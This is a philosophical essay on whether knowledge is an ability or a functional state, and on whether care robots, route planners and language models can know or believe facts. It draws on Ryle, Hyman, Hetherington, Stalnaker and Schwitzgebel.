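# Knowledge as ability and functional role, and whether artificial systems know things

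## What is being claimed when someone says that a machine knows something?

People often say that a navigation system knows the way home, or that a chatbot knows that Paris is the capital of France. Whether they are right is a question for epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, and for the philosophy of mind, which studies what it is to have thoughts and beliefs. Some accounts in these fields explain knowledge in terms of what a thing can do, and others in terms of how its inner states cause one another and its behaviour. Neither kind of account requires the knower to be biological, so a debate that used to be mostly about people now includes robots and language models.

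Suppose a robot assists the nurses in a care home. At pill time it enters a client's room and goes straight to the second drawer on the left, where the pills are. Another robot of the same make has to search the room. It is natural to say that the first robot knows where the pills are and the second does not. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who gives this example in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, thinks such talk will prove practically unavoidable because it lets people predict what each robot will do.

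### Three readings of the sentence

Someone who says that a robot knows which drawer the pills are in may mean it literally: the robot has the same relation to that fact as the night nurse does, and "knows" means the same thing for both. Or the speaker may be using a convenient way of talking, without being committed to the view that the robot is a knower. Or they may be using "knows" in a new sense, invented or extended for machines, in which the sentence is true but credits the robot with less than it would credit the nurse.

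The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of the convenient way of talking. Datteri (2025), on how people think about robots, cites a passage in which Dennett denies that his definition commits him to systems really having beliefs and desires. The definition says only that one can explain and predict what systems do by ascribing such states to them. That is enough for many purposes. In an example from Datteri (2026), a family deciding whether to install an assistive robot in an elderly aunt's flat needs to predict how it will behave and whether it will harm her.

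Datteri's 2025 paper distinguishes several attitudes covered by "only a way of talking". An eliminativist thinks the robot has no mental states, and an agnostic takes no view. A reductionist thinks something non-mental makes the sentence true, such as a coordinate on the robot's disk. A functionalist may answer that a coordinate with the right causes and effects is a belief, so the line between reductionism and the literal reading depends on one's theory of belief. A fictionalist treats the robot's knowledge as part of a story. An instrumentalist postulates the knowledge to make predictions, much as one accepts a premise for the sake of argument.

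Datteri also doubts that anyone can ascribe a belief to a robot without committing to whether the belief is real. In his view, ascribing a belief means taking a position on whether the robot has it, though someone can say the words without ascribing anything. If he is right, the instrumentalist at the care home uses the vocabulary of knowledge without ascribing knowledge. It is largely unknown which attitude ordinary speakers hold. Thellman and colleagues (2026) note that people tend to deny that robots have minds when researchers ask them outright, but criticize the usual yes-or-no questions as too restrictive.

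A speaker who says "I don't mean it literally" must still explain what he does mean, as the Blog of the APA's *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2024) argues about "know", "think" and "infer". Several writers have tried to do this by defining a new sense. Schwitzgebel's term is belief*. Roughly, a system has the belief* that the pills are in the drawer if it is disposed to behave as a believer would, and the term leaves open whether the system is conscious. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) proposes that language models can have *tacit knowledge*, the philosopher Martin Davies's technical term for knowledge that a network can have without explicit rules. Yildirim and Paul, whose work *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews, use *instrumental knowledge* to mean statistical connections that make useful predictions possible without the grounded, conceptual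 understanding that people have.

Goddu and colleagues responded, according to the same review, that language models don't know anything in the human sense. It is unclear how far this contradicts Yildirim and Paul, who had already set the human sense aside. One can consistently hold that the models have instrumental knowledge but not the human kind. The remaining dispute is whether instrumental knowledge should be called knowledge.

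The extended sense of a word can also become its ordinary sense. Schwitzgebel remarks that nobody can easily pronounce the asterisk, and he expects people to drop it and eventually hear the extended use as the plain meaning of the word. He thinks a robot of this sort is at best an in-between case of a believer in present-day English, since on his view believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences. Decades from now, "the robot believes the pills are in the drawer" might be literally true because the meaning of "believes" had changed.

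### Belief, knowledge and truth

To assess the literal reading, we need some idea of what knowing is. The nurse knows that the pills are in the second drawer on the left. The that-clause states the proposition the nurse knows, and a proposition is something that can be true or false. Different sentences can express the same proposition, as "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006).

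English also uses "know" for knowing a person and for knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, and neither is the same as knowing a fact. The care robots show why the difference matters. Both know how to fetch pills, in whatever sense robots know anything, since both can roll to a drawer and open it. The searching robot even knows how to find pills that are not where it looked first, but it lacks one fact, namely where the pills are. "Knows where" is slightly awkward here because no that-clause follows the verb. The simplest reading is that the robot would know, of some particular drawer, that the pills are in it, although philosophers still argue about how such phrases relate to knowledge of propositions.

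Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking a proposition to be true. The word doesn't imply doubt, and people can believe something without thinking about it. Most adults believe that they have heads, for example, but rarely consider the question. Unlike a passing thought, a standing belief of this kind persists while the person thinks about other things. Knowledge can be standing in the same way. The nurse still knows where the pills are while she eats her lunch, and if the robot knows where they are, it still knows while it is charging.

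Nearly everyone agrees that knowledge, unlike belief, must be true, and philosophers therefore call the verb "know" *factive*. For example, nobody knows that Hillary Clinton won the 2016 election, because she lost it. Some people say that they "knew" she would win, and the philosopher Allan Hazlett has argued from remarks like this that the verb is not factive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) reports that most epistemologists consider such remarks exaggerations.

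Schwitzgebel illustrates factivity with a variant of the robot case, modelled on a developmental psychology test of whether children understand false belief. Somebody moves the pills while the robot is away. At pill time the robot heads for the same drawer as yesterday, and onlookers will now say that it *thinks* the pills are there. Nothing inside the robot has changed. It has lost its claim to knowledge because somebody moved the pills, so an engineer who examined only the machine could not tell whether it knows where they are.

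True belief does not seem to be enough either. A man who flips coins and always feels sure of tails will be right about half the time, and he never knows. The traditional definition deals with him by adding a condition. A subject S knows that P if and only if

- P is true,
- S believes that P, and
- S is justified in believing that P.

*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) gives a counterexample to the definition in its title. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket without knowing it. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he is right by luck, and Gettier concludes that he does not know.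 Epistemologists have since proposed many repairs to the definition but have not agreed on any.

Ordinary speech is often less demanding than the definition. A teacher who wants to find out how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria counts the ones who answer "Vienna" and doesn't ask about their grounds. Some epistemologists infer that "knows" has a lightweight sense, which requires only true belief; others think the teacher is speaking loosely. The dispute matters for machines because people often seem to apply the teacher's method to chatbots in everyday talk, saying that a chatbot knows something because it gave the right answer.

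Even the belief condition has critics. In a case Colin Radford published in 1966, a man called Albert gives 1603 as the year Queen Elizabeth died. Albert thinks he is guessing, but he gets most such questions right because he learned the dates long ago and never forgot them. Radford held that Albert knows the date but does not believe it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that many ordinary speakers react the same way. One natural explanation is that they care more about whether Albert can produce the answer than whether he feels sure of it.

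### Dispositions

An ability like Albert's is one kind of *disposition*, a property of responding in a certain way if certain conditions arise. Fragility is the standard example. A fragile glass would break if struck, and it is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Dispositions are a good fit for standing knowledge because it also persists when it isn't being used.

The "would break if struck" formula is only an approximation. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, gives its general form: a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus. He calls this simple account false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects the counterexamples. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material would survive a blow, though most people would say it is as fragile as ever. A dead electrical wire would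 conduct if touched by a conductor, provided it were attached to a device that made it live at the moment of contact, but it is dead until then.

It is easy to construct similar cases with robots. A robot with a jammed wheel will not reach the drawer, but it would be odd to conclude that it no longer knows where the pills are. Another robot has no record of the pills but downloads their location the instant anyone asks for them. It would roll straight to the drawer, but we can at least doubt whether it knew where they were before the request.

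Some philosophers keep the simple account and say that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Lewis instead amended the account to require that the thing have some property of its own which, if the thing kept it for long enough, would join with the stimulus in causing the response. So an account that begins with what a thing would do may end up referring to what is inside it.

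The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle classed knowing as an ability and believing as a tendency. An ability, such as being able to tell the time correctly, is a disposition whose exercise is a success, while the exercise of a tendency may succeed or fail. One family of views follows Ryle in taking knowledge of a fact to be a pattern of abilities. On these views, the robot knows where the pills are if it can fetch them, tell a nurse where they are and notice when they have gone. The other family, functionalism, takes knowing to be a state with a certain causal role. On this view, the robot must be in a state that results from its past interactions with the drawer and now guides what it does and says.

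### Language models, chatbots and agents

Most of the systems that people now credit with knowledge produce text. A *language model* is a neural network that engineers have trained to predict text in units called tokens, which are typically parts of words. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) describes training in which the network repeatedly predicts the next word (or a hidden one) in a large body of writing. Its errors lead to small changes in its *weights*, the numbers that determine what output it gives for each input. The weights stay fixed after training ends. When a user supplies a prompt, the model computes the probability of each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and feeds the lengthened text back into the model, repeating the process to produce an answer one token at a time. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) also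 describes this loop. To make a *chatbot*, a company trains the model further, partly on human judgements of its answers, and adds an interface where the model writes one side of a conversation. A *language agent* is a language model with software that supplies memory and tools, such as a search engine. The software carries out commands in the model's text and adds the results to the prompt, and the model then produces the next step.

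Turning a model into a chatbot affects how people hear the word "knows". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) observes that both the interface and the extra training encourage replies in the first person, which strengthens the impression of a single subject with stable beliefs. The underlying system is less unified, and can hold information in different places. A model can give the capital of France in any conversation because training changed its weights. If a user tells it that the pills are in the second drawer on the left, the weights stay the same, and the model can use the information only while the sentence remains in its prompt. An agent can save the sentence to a file and retrieve it the next day, as a forgetful nurse might with a notebook.

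## In what sense is knowing a fact an ability?

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) distinguishes abilities from tendencies, calling "know" a capacity verb and "believe" a tendency verb. One of his examples of a capacity is a child's ability to tell the time. A child who calls out times at random will sometimes be right but cannot tell the time, because that requires giving answers that agree with the clock wherever its hands are. A cricketer may score from a careless stroke, but Ryle says that someone can do a thing only if he succeeds reasonably often without luck.

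He counts a man as knowing French if the man can cope with most ordinary tasks in it. Such a man still knows French when he is asleep, drunk or in a panic, and even if he cannot manage a highly technical treatise.

Ryle argues that "know" belongs with words for skills and "believe" with words for motives. A person who believes that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin skates warily, warns other skaters, imagines disasters and objects when someone says the ice is thick. A person who *knows* that the ice is thin, and cares about it, does all of this too, so Ryle distinguishes knowing from believing by how people talk about them. They ask how someone knows a thing but why he believes it, much as they ask how someone ties a knot but why he wants to tie it. They also call beliefs obstinate, wavering or fanatical, and beg one another to give them up, but it makes no sense to talk about knowledge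 in these ways.

In section 150 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein describes the grammar of "know" as close to that of "can" and "is able to". This suggests that knowing a fact may be an ability, but doesn't settle the question. It is fairly clear what a child who can tell the time is able to do, but much less clear what someone is able to do just by knowing that the ice is thin.

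### What the knower is able to do

Ryle's Oxford predecessor John Cook Wilson thought that standing knowledge of a fact is a capacity to be conscious of it, a kind of awareness he called *apprehension*. Someone who knows geometry has learned its truths and can bring them to mind at will. Longworth (2025), in *Knowledge as a Capacity*, stresses that apprehension is factive, since nobody can be aware that the ice is thin when it is thick. Cook Wilson also thought it a mistake to try to explain apprehension in terms of anything simpler.

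Ryle denied that there is any one act in which knowledge shows itself. He held that "know" signifies abilities to do many different kinds of things, and that philosophers who look for a special act of knowing end up hiding it in the knower's "secret grotto". Peter Geach raised a worry about this view in 1957. A skater who knows that the ice is thin can keep to the edge, warn a friend, answer a question and infer that the pond won't bear a horse. If those are separate abilities, it is hard to see why they add up to one piece of knowledge. Ryle says that the believer's various reactions hang on a common "propositional hook", meaning that the phrase "thin ice" would occur in a description of each. But this shows only that the reactions share a topic, which is also true of the reactions of someone with a false belief about the ice.

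Longworth, following John Hyman and Michael Kremer, finds a better answer in Ryle's text. They read Ryle as describing an *adverbial* capacity, a capacity to do whatever one does in a certain manner. For example, a person can drive, write or cook carefully, and taking care is not an extra activity alongside the driving. Similarly, the skater can turn back, telephone for help or feel nervous *in the light of the fact* that the ice is thin. These responses have little in common except that the fact is the skater's reason for each.

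### Hyman's definition and the misinformed skater

In 1999, Hyman turned this idea into a definition, on which someone knows a fact if and only if that fact can be their reason for doing, believing, wanting or doubting something. The list is open-ended. In *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, Campbell gives the example of knowing that the pangolin is endangered. A person who knows this can, for that reason, give money to a wildlife charity, feel sad, or doubt that she will ever see a pangolin in the wild.

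Hyman's definition makes knowledge more than true belief, and an example from Jennifer Hornsby, which Longworth quotes, shows why. A normally reliable friend tells Edmund that the ice in the middle of the pond is dangerously thin. The friend has no idea whether it is and only wants Edmund to stay away from the middle. Edmund believes him and keeps to the edge. The ice in the middle happens to be thin.

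Edmund's belief is true, and he had a respectable ground for it. But he kept to the edge because he *believed* the ice was thin, not because it was thin. He believed it because of what his friend said, and the state of the ice had no influence on the friend, so it had none on Edmund either. A second skater who tested the ice with a pole could keep to the edge for the reason that the ice is thin, which Edmund could not do. Longworth concludes from cases like this that whenever someone acts, thinks or feels something in the light of a fact, they know that fact.

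The principle doesn't cover every use of "because". Edmund might stop skating because he is drunk, without having noticed that he is drunk. His drunkenness then explains why he stops, but it isn't his reason for stopping. Longworth calls this an external explanation, as opposed to an internal one, in which the agent acts for the reason mentioned.

Hyman tests his definition on a Gettier case from Jonathan Dancy. Henry sees John McEnroe win the Wimbledon final on television and infers that McEnroe is this year's champion. The cameras have failed and Henry is watching a recording of last year's match, but at that moment McEnroe is winning again. Henry remembers that his brother had a bet on McEnroe and concludes that his brother has won £100. If Henry later found out about the recording, he could say, "I thought my brother had won because I thought McEnroe was the champion." It would be odd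 for him to say that he thought so because McEnroe *was* the champion. So Hyman's definition implies, as most philosophers want, that Henry does not know that McEnroe is the champion.

Other cases are harder for Hyman's definition to handle. Hughes (2014), in *Is knowledge the ability to φ for the reason that p?*, argues that the definition fails in Gettier cases where the fact helps to cause the belief. Campbell reports that critics have used "fake barn" cases. In the standard version, a driver looks at a real barn in a district full of barn fronts that would have fooled him. The barn causes his belief, and it seems natural to say that he stops to take a photograph because there is a barn there. Yet many philosophers deny that he knows there is. Campbell finds the objection unconvincing, while Buckareff (2016), in a review of Hyman's 2015 book *Action, Knowledge, and Will*, says that arguments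 by Dustin Locke and others keep him from fully agreeing with Hyman. The objection is only as strong as the claim that the driver doesn't know, since someone who thinks he does can keep the definition.

### Hetherington and better or worse knowledge

Stephen Hetherington also holds that knowledge is an ability, but he doesn't look for a single manner of acting that unifies it. In his 2011 book *How to Know*, he proposes that knowing that p is the ability to manifest various accurate representations of p. A person who knows that she is in a certain room can believe this accurately, describe her situation, answer questions about it and reason from it. Hetherington takes these abilities to be the knowledge itself, rather than merely its effects.

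In *Knowledge as Potential for Action* (2017), Hetherington imagines someone asking you whether you know that 58 + 68 = 126. You calculate, accept the result and say "126". He asks where in this process you have found a belief that persists from one moment to the next. You notice only the calculating, the accepting and the speaking. David Hume had argued that a person who looks inward finds particular experiences but no lasting self, and concluded that a self is a bundle of experiences. Hetherington likewise takes a piece of knowledge to be a bundle of abilities, so he can accept much of what worried Geach.

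Hetherington's view fits standing knowledge well. Suppose a woman looks at a barn and pays no attention to the colour of its roof. On his view, she knows that the roof is red if she could picture or describe the colour when asked, even if nobody ever asks. His argument from introspection is weaker because, as he admits, people don't find abilities by looking inward either. A defender of lasting beliefs can say that we learn about them as we learn about abilities, from what people go on to do.

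Abilities come in degrees, so on this account knowledge does too. Hetherington discusses Kate, a student in Blake Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's version of Radford's case. Kate has studied for her exam, but she panics when the teacher announces that time is nearly up, and she writes the correct year of Queen Elizabeth's death without any confidence. Hetherington accepts that Kate knows the date without believing it, but holds that she knows it less well than a calm student would, because she can do less with it. She would hedge her answer if she could, and might skip the question if the exam allowed. For Hetherington, believing a fact can strengthen knowledge of it but isn't necessary for knowing it.

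This conflicts with the usual view that knowing a fact is all or nothing. If two people know that Vienna is the capital of Austria and one is an expert, we tend to say that she knows more *about* Vienna, not that she knows this fact better. Hetherington also needs to say how many abilities are enough for knowledge, but he says only that the bundle must be strong enough.

### Paralysis, and the word "can"

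Suppose an injury leaves the nurse in the care home completely paralysed. She can no longer fetch the pills, point to the drawer or tell anyone where they are. If her knowledge were an ability to do those things, the injury would have destroyed it, but it seems obvious that she still knows where the pills are.

All these accounts can allow for this, because none of them restricts the exercise of knowledge to bodily movement. The paralysed nurse can be aware that the pills are in the second drawer, which is all Cook Wilson asks. She can picture the drawer accurately, as Hetherington requires. On Hyman's definition, the fact can be her reason for worrying when she sees a colleague open the wrong drawer.

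A general anaesthetic raises a harder problem, since it stops the nurse from thinking as well as moving. Ryle distinguishes several senses of "can" with examples about swimming. One person can swim because he has learned and not forgotten. Another can swim only in the sense that he is able to learn. A fish lying inert in the mud can swim because it isn't disabled. The anaesthetised nurse can use the fact in the first sense, because she has learned it and not forgotten it, even though nothing will get her to use it for the next hour. Her ability therefore depends on something that lasts in her through that hour, whether or not anyone can say what it is.

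Timothy Williamson uses the same looseness to object to Hyman. My eyes are open, but I can easily close them and then do something because they are closed. So in a sense I can act for that reason now, although I don't know that my eyes are closed, since they aren't. Longworth gives a cleaner example, in which the fact is real. It is raining and I don't know it, but I could find out by glancing out of the window. So in some sense I can take an umbrella because it is raining.

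The natural reply is that I have only the capacity to *acquire* the relevant capacity, like a non-swimmer who is able to learn to swim. Longworth suggests that a defender of Hyman could require the person to be able to act on the fact without first changing. By that standard, the robot in the previous section that downloads the location of the pills when someone asks for them would not know where they are before the download, though it could find out, as I can by looking out of the window.

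### Is knowledge the ability or the thing that explains it?

Campbell accepts Hyman's view that knowing a fact is being able to use it as a reason. She adds that some state of the person usually underlies this ability but is distinct from it, just as a bird's physiology partly explains its ability to fly but is distinct from that ability. When someone knows that the pangolin is endangered, the underlying state is a belief.

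Campbell thinks that when people know what they are intentionally doing, this ability rests on intention rather than belief. Suppose a woman says she is going to the bar, but meets her housemate on the way, starts chatting and absent-mindedly walks home with her. When a friend phones to ask where she is, she will say that she meant to go to the bar, not that all her evidence had suggested she was going there. So one kind of ability may rest on quite different states, much as a dog and a snake can both swim with very different bodies. Campbell is writing about people, but her distinction allows for a machine whose ability rests on something unlike a human belief.

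Others would say that knowledge explains the ability. The regular nurse can let the location of the pills guide her because she knows it, and a temporary nurse can't because she doesn't. If knowing a fact just is being able to be guided by it, these explanations look empty, like saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it has the power to make people sleepy. Longworth finds it plausible that ignorance of a fact explains why someone cannot act on it, and not the other way around.

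Cook Wilson's side can account for this. Longworth quotes a comparison from Aristotle: sight is a capacity to see things, not a capacity to move, although people would hardly move without it. Knowledge might likewise be a capacity to bring facts to mind, and acting on those facts might take separate capacities. Longworth looks for an argument in Ryle that would rule this out and does not find one. Both sides can accept that acting in the light of a fact requires knowing it. But it doesn't follow that knowing a fact makes someone able to act on it, because acting may take a further capacity.

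Longworth concedes that there may be something "a little scholastic" about asking which capacity should be called knowledge, since human knowers have both. The question seems less idle for a machine, because facts might guide what a program does without the program being conscious of anything. Whether the program knows those facts would then depend on which capacity counts as knowledge.

### Stanley and Williamson's reply

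Hetherington says that knowing a fact is an ability, specifically knowing *how* to do various things. Jason Stanley and Williamson argued the reverse in 2001, that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if there is a way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride. She must also think of it in a practical manner, so reading a description of the method isn't enough.

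Hetherington retells Ryle's argument against views of this family, which Ryle called *intellectualism*. Suppose that riding a bicycle skilfully requires applying knowledge of some proposition about how to ride. Applying that knowledge can itself be done well or badly, so it too is an intelligent action. By the same principle, it requires applying knowledge of a second proposition, about how to apply the first. That requires a third, and so on without end. Since people do ride bicycles, Ryle concludes that people can act intelligently without applying known propositions.

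Stanley and Williamson deny that using knowledge always takes a further intelligent act. A man leaving a room uses his knowledge that the door opens when he turns the knob simply by turning the knob, often automatically. He doesn't first consider the proposition and then skilfully apply it. If they are right, the regress doesn't start. Hetherington assumes for the sake of argument that Ryle was right, so he doesn't try to settle the matter.

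If Stanley and Williamson are right, Hetherington's account is circular, since it explains knowledge of facts by knowing how, which is itself knowledge of facts. He might do better to speak only of abilities. Being able to do something is different from knowing how to do it anyway, since people are able to digest food but nobody would say they know how to. Hyman's definition is less open to the charge of circularity because it mentions reasons and abilities but not knowing how.

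Hyman can agree with some of what the intellectualists say. Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, observe that knowledge depends on skill. An expert taster, for instance, can tell from a sip that he has been given a Bordeaux. Hyman can say that the taster came to know this through his skill, and that his knowledge is a new ability to act on the fact, for example by serving the wine with lamb.

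### A route planner and a closed road

A route planner is a program that finds the quickest way to drive somewhere. One morning a water main bursts and the council closes Mill Road. An official enters the closure in a database, which sends it to the planner, and the planner directs a driver over the bridge instead. If Mill Road had been open, there would have been no entry and the planner would have sent the driver along it.

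Now suppose the data feed froze last Tuesday and has been sending the planner the same list of closures ever since. Mill Road is on that list because of roadworks that ended days ago. This morning the main bursts and the council closes the road again, but the planner never receives the update. It still treats the road as closed and directs the driver over the bridge.

Plato's *Meno* contains a puzzle about two guides on the road to Larissa, one of whom knows the way while the other has only a true opinion. If both get there, it is hard to say why the first is a better guide. Hyman (2010) argues in *The road to Larissa* that nobody can solve the puzzle while thinking of knowledge as a kind of belief. If knowledge is instead the ability to be guided by a fact, this morning's two planners differ even though both drivers arrive on time, because the closure of Mill Road guides one planner, if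 it guides either, and plays no part in what the other does.

So the planner with the frozen feed fails Hyman's test for the same reason Edmund does. It also fails Ryle's test, because its reports about Mill Road do not change with the state of the road, much like those of a child who says "ten o'clock" all day and is right at ten.

Hetherington's verdict is harder to predict. Today the planner can mark the closure on a map, mention it to the driver and calculate a way round it, and each of these actions represents the road accurately. In *How to Know* he argues that people in Gettier's situations can have knowledge, so he could count this as a poor kind of knowledge. But he also wants the actions that express knowledge to be reliable, and the planner's actions are right only because a pipe burst under a road that happened to be on an old list.

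The planner with the sound feed avoids Mill Road because the road is closed. It satisfies Hyman's definition only if the closure is its reason for the detour and not merely a cause of it. A river may also change course because a landslide has blocked its bed, but nobody thinks the river has a reason for doing so.

Some philosophers would say that it can be. As Buckareff explains, Hyman attributes agency to anything whose parts have different functions, not only to creatures that form intentions. That alone does not show that a planner acts for reasons, because Hyman treats agency and reasons as separate topics. But Buckareff suggests that an animal such as a spider might have a state that plays the role of an intention, even if the animal does not represent it as one, and one could extend this suggestion to machines.

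By the same reasoning, the closure might play the role of a reason in the planner. It counts against Mill Road only because the program is searching for a quick way through. If the driver is delivering pipes to the repair crew, the same closure will lead the planner to send him to Mill Road. A landslide's effect on a river doesn't depend on a goal in this way. A more capable planner could also warn other drivers, change its estimate of when a bus will arrive, and question a report that a lorry has just driven down the road. It would then be doing several of the things on Hyman's list.

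Other philosophers would say that the planner only responds to causes. On their view, acting for a reason means taking a fact to count in favour of what one does, and only the driver and the engineers do that. The engineers took closures to count in favour of detours and wrote the program accordingly. In the program, a closure is a change to some numbers, and it would have the same effect on the result if the numbers described water flowing through pipes.

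Longworth offers an argument that would support this side. People sometimes know a fact but can't act on it because they can't recall it when they need it. So the capacity to bring facts to consciousness seems to be part of the capacity to act in light of them. He finds it plausible that nobody acts for a reason without being conscious of that reason. If so, an unconscious planner never acts for a reason, however flexible it is.

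But the examples of forgetting show only that stored knowledge must become active before it can guide anyone, not that it must become *conscious*. The planner also has to load the closure from memory before the closure can affect a route, and a person may brake for a red light while thinking about dinner. Longworth is more confident of a weaker claim, that acting for a reason without being aware of it is in some way incomplete.

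If the first answer is right, the planner with the sound feed meets Hyman's definition and so knows that Mill Road is closed, though it can do very little with that fact. If awareness is necessary, the planner knows nothing about Mill Road, and being able to do more with the closure would not change that.

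## What do dispositional theories say a belief is?

Ryle's skater, who believes that the ice is thin, tends to act, speak and feel in certain ways. According to *dispositionalism*, the belief is just this pattern of tendencies, whatever produces it. Most philosophers think that knowing something requires believing it. If dispositionalists are right, a machine with suitable tendencies would meet that condition for knowledge.

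### Ramsey's bets

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey tied belief to action in the 1920s. In "Facts and Propositions" (1927), he remarks that we can say a chicken believes a certain kind of caterpillar to be poisonous, and mean only that it won't eat such caterpillars because of its unpleasant experiences with them. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, he proposes to measure the strength of a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. He thought feelings of conviction were a poor guide, since people have hardly any feelings about the things they take most for granted.

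One way to do this is to offer a bet. Suppose a ticket pays £10 if the pills are in the second drawer and nothing if they aren't, and the most the nurse would pay for it is £8. Her degree of belief that the pills are there is then 8/10, or 0.8. If she pays £7, then by her own estimate she has a 0.8 chance of gaining £3 and a 0.2 chance of losing £7, so her expected gain is 0.8 × £3 − 0.2 × £7 = £1. If she pays £9, she can expect to lose £1. At £8 the expected gains and losses cancel out, so she won't pay more than that.

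Ramsey considered this method sound in principle but inexact. It assumes that the nurse cares about money, that nothing else she cares about is at stake, and that each extra pound is worth as much to her as the last. If the £8 is her bus fare home, she will offer less for the ticket without being any less confident. If she enjoys gambling, she may offer more. If the prize were £1 million, hardly anyone who was 80% confident would pay £800,000. So we can infer what she believes from the price only if we already know something about what she wants.

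Bets are just one kind of action, and Ramsey's own example doesn't involve money. A traveller at a crossroads takes the road he thinks is right, then sees someone across the fields who could direct him. The surer he is of the road, the less far he will walk to ask. Suppose arriving at the right place is worth 8 units more to him than arriving at the wrong one, and the longest detour he would make is equivalent to losing 2 units. If his degree of belief that the road is right is p, his expected loss from carrying on without asking is (1 − p) × 8. The longest detour is only just worth making, so that loss must equal 2, and p is 0.75.

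### Stalnaker's paired definitions

Ramsey's measurements rely on assumptions about desire, and Robert Stalnaker wrote this dependence into his definitions. He gave them in his book *Inquiry* (1984), and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, later applied them to artificial systems. In slightly different words, they are:

- Someone desires that P if and only if they are disposed to do things that would tend to make P true, supposing that all their beliefs were true.
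- Someone believes that P if and only if they are disposed to do things that would tend to get them what they desire, supposing that P and the rest of their beliefs were true.

The dispositional definition allows for false beliefs. Suppose a nurse wants her client to have some pills and opens the second drawer to get them. If somebody moved the pills overnight, she will fail, but she still believes they are in the drawer, because she is doing what would succeed if they were there.

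It also seems to imply that everyone believes every mathematical truth. An action that would succeed if the pills were in the drawer would also succeed if the pills were in the drawer and 91 were 7 × 13, because 91 is 7 × 13 in every possible situation. The nurse therefore seems to believe that 91 is 7 × 13, even if she would say that 91 is prime. Stalnaker accepted that there is only one necessarily true proposition and that everyone believes it. He explained mathematical ignorance as ignorance about which sentences express that proposition. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, and it is a reason to think that belief involves other dispositions besides the disposition to act successfully.

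### Schwitzgebel's stereotypes

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) uses the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this is disposed to say so when it is relevant, to go to the fridge if she wants a beer, and to offer one to a thirsty guest. He calls these *behavioural* dispositions. *Phenomenal* dispositions are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised if the beer is gone. *Cognitive* dispositions are dispositions to enter other mental states, such as concluding that there is beer in the house.

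Schwitzgebel calls the whole cluster of dispositions the *dispositional stereotype* for the belief. A stereotypical tiger has stripes and four legs, but a tiger with three legs is still a tiger. Similarly, no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for believing that there is beer in the fridge. A person believes it if she matches the stereotype closely enough and in appropriate respects.

Which respects are appropriate depends on the context. A child learns for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but she isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees or warriors. We may well say she believes they landed in 1620 if we want to know how she'll do in a quiz on dates, but we may hesitate to say so if we want to know how much history she understands. Schwitzgebel thinks her state of mind is the same in both cases, and only the best way to describe it changes.

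Schwitzgebel compares beliefs with personality traits. A hot-tempered man is disposed to respond angrily to small provocations, to get frustrated quickly and to stay angry long after a quarrel. Something in his brain presumably gives him these dispositions, but another man with all the same dispositions and a very different brain would be hot-tempered too. Schwitzgebel thinks the same is true of believing that there is beer in the fridge.

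People can partly match a stereotype, as in Schwitzgebel's example of Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She criticizes a friend whose daughter uses drugs, and sincerely denies that her own son does. But when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and sees through his denials. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would take it back. Schwitzgebel holds that Geraldine is in between believing and not believing that her son smokes marijuana, and that once we have described all her dispositions, there is nothing left to discover about what she really believes.

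A single degree of belief doesn't describe Geraldine well. Someone whose degree of belief is 0.6 is mildly confident whenever the question comes up. At lunch, Geraldine would pay almost nothing for a ticket that pays out if her son smokes, but at two in the morning she would pay close to the full prize. The average of these prices wouldn't describe her at either time. Forgetting can also vary with the situation, as when a man can't recall his old phone number but recognizes it in a list with complete confidence.

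### Masks, finks and mimics

A much cruder theory would identify the belief that the pills are in the second drawer with one conditional, that the person says "in the second drawer" if someone asks where the pills are. Conditionals like this fail for beliefs in the same ways they fail for fragile glasses and electrical wires.

A *mask* stops a disposition from showing without removing it. Packing around a fragile glass, for example, masks the glass's disposition to break. Schwitzgebel's character Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, but he is stingy, so when a guest asks for a beer, he says he has none. His stinginess masks his disposition to tell people about the beer.

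A *fink* adds or removes a disposition at the moment of the test, like a device that makes a dead wire live when something touches it. For example, a man believes that he locked his front door until his wife asks whether he did. Her question makes him doubt it, and he says he doesn't know. In the opposite case, a man has no idea how many buttons his shirt has, but if you asked him, he would count them and tell you.

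A *mimic* gives the right response for the wrong reason. If you ask an actor in rehearsal where the pills are, he may say "in the second drawer" only because that is his next line.

Dispositionalists usually reply that the conditionals hold only *other things being equal*. This is a reasonable qualification, since many scientific generalizations have similar exceptions. A river erodes the outside bank at a bend, but not when the river is frozen. Similarly, Joe stays silent because he wants to keep his beer, and he might fail to fetch one because he was paralyzed, but in either case he could still believe it was there. If he denied having beer and had no such excuse, we would naturally conclude that he didn't realize it was there.

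Schwitzgebel doubts that there is an informative rule for telling which failures to excuse. He considers excusing a failure if it is confined to a narrow range of circumstances, as Joe's is if he would go straight to the fridge once his guest had left. But he admits that this only spells out what "other things being equal" already meant. So people who disagree about whether someone has a belief are likely to disagree about whether to excuse the failure as well.

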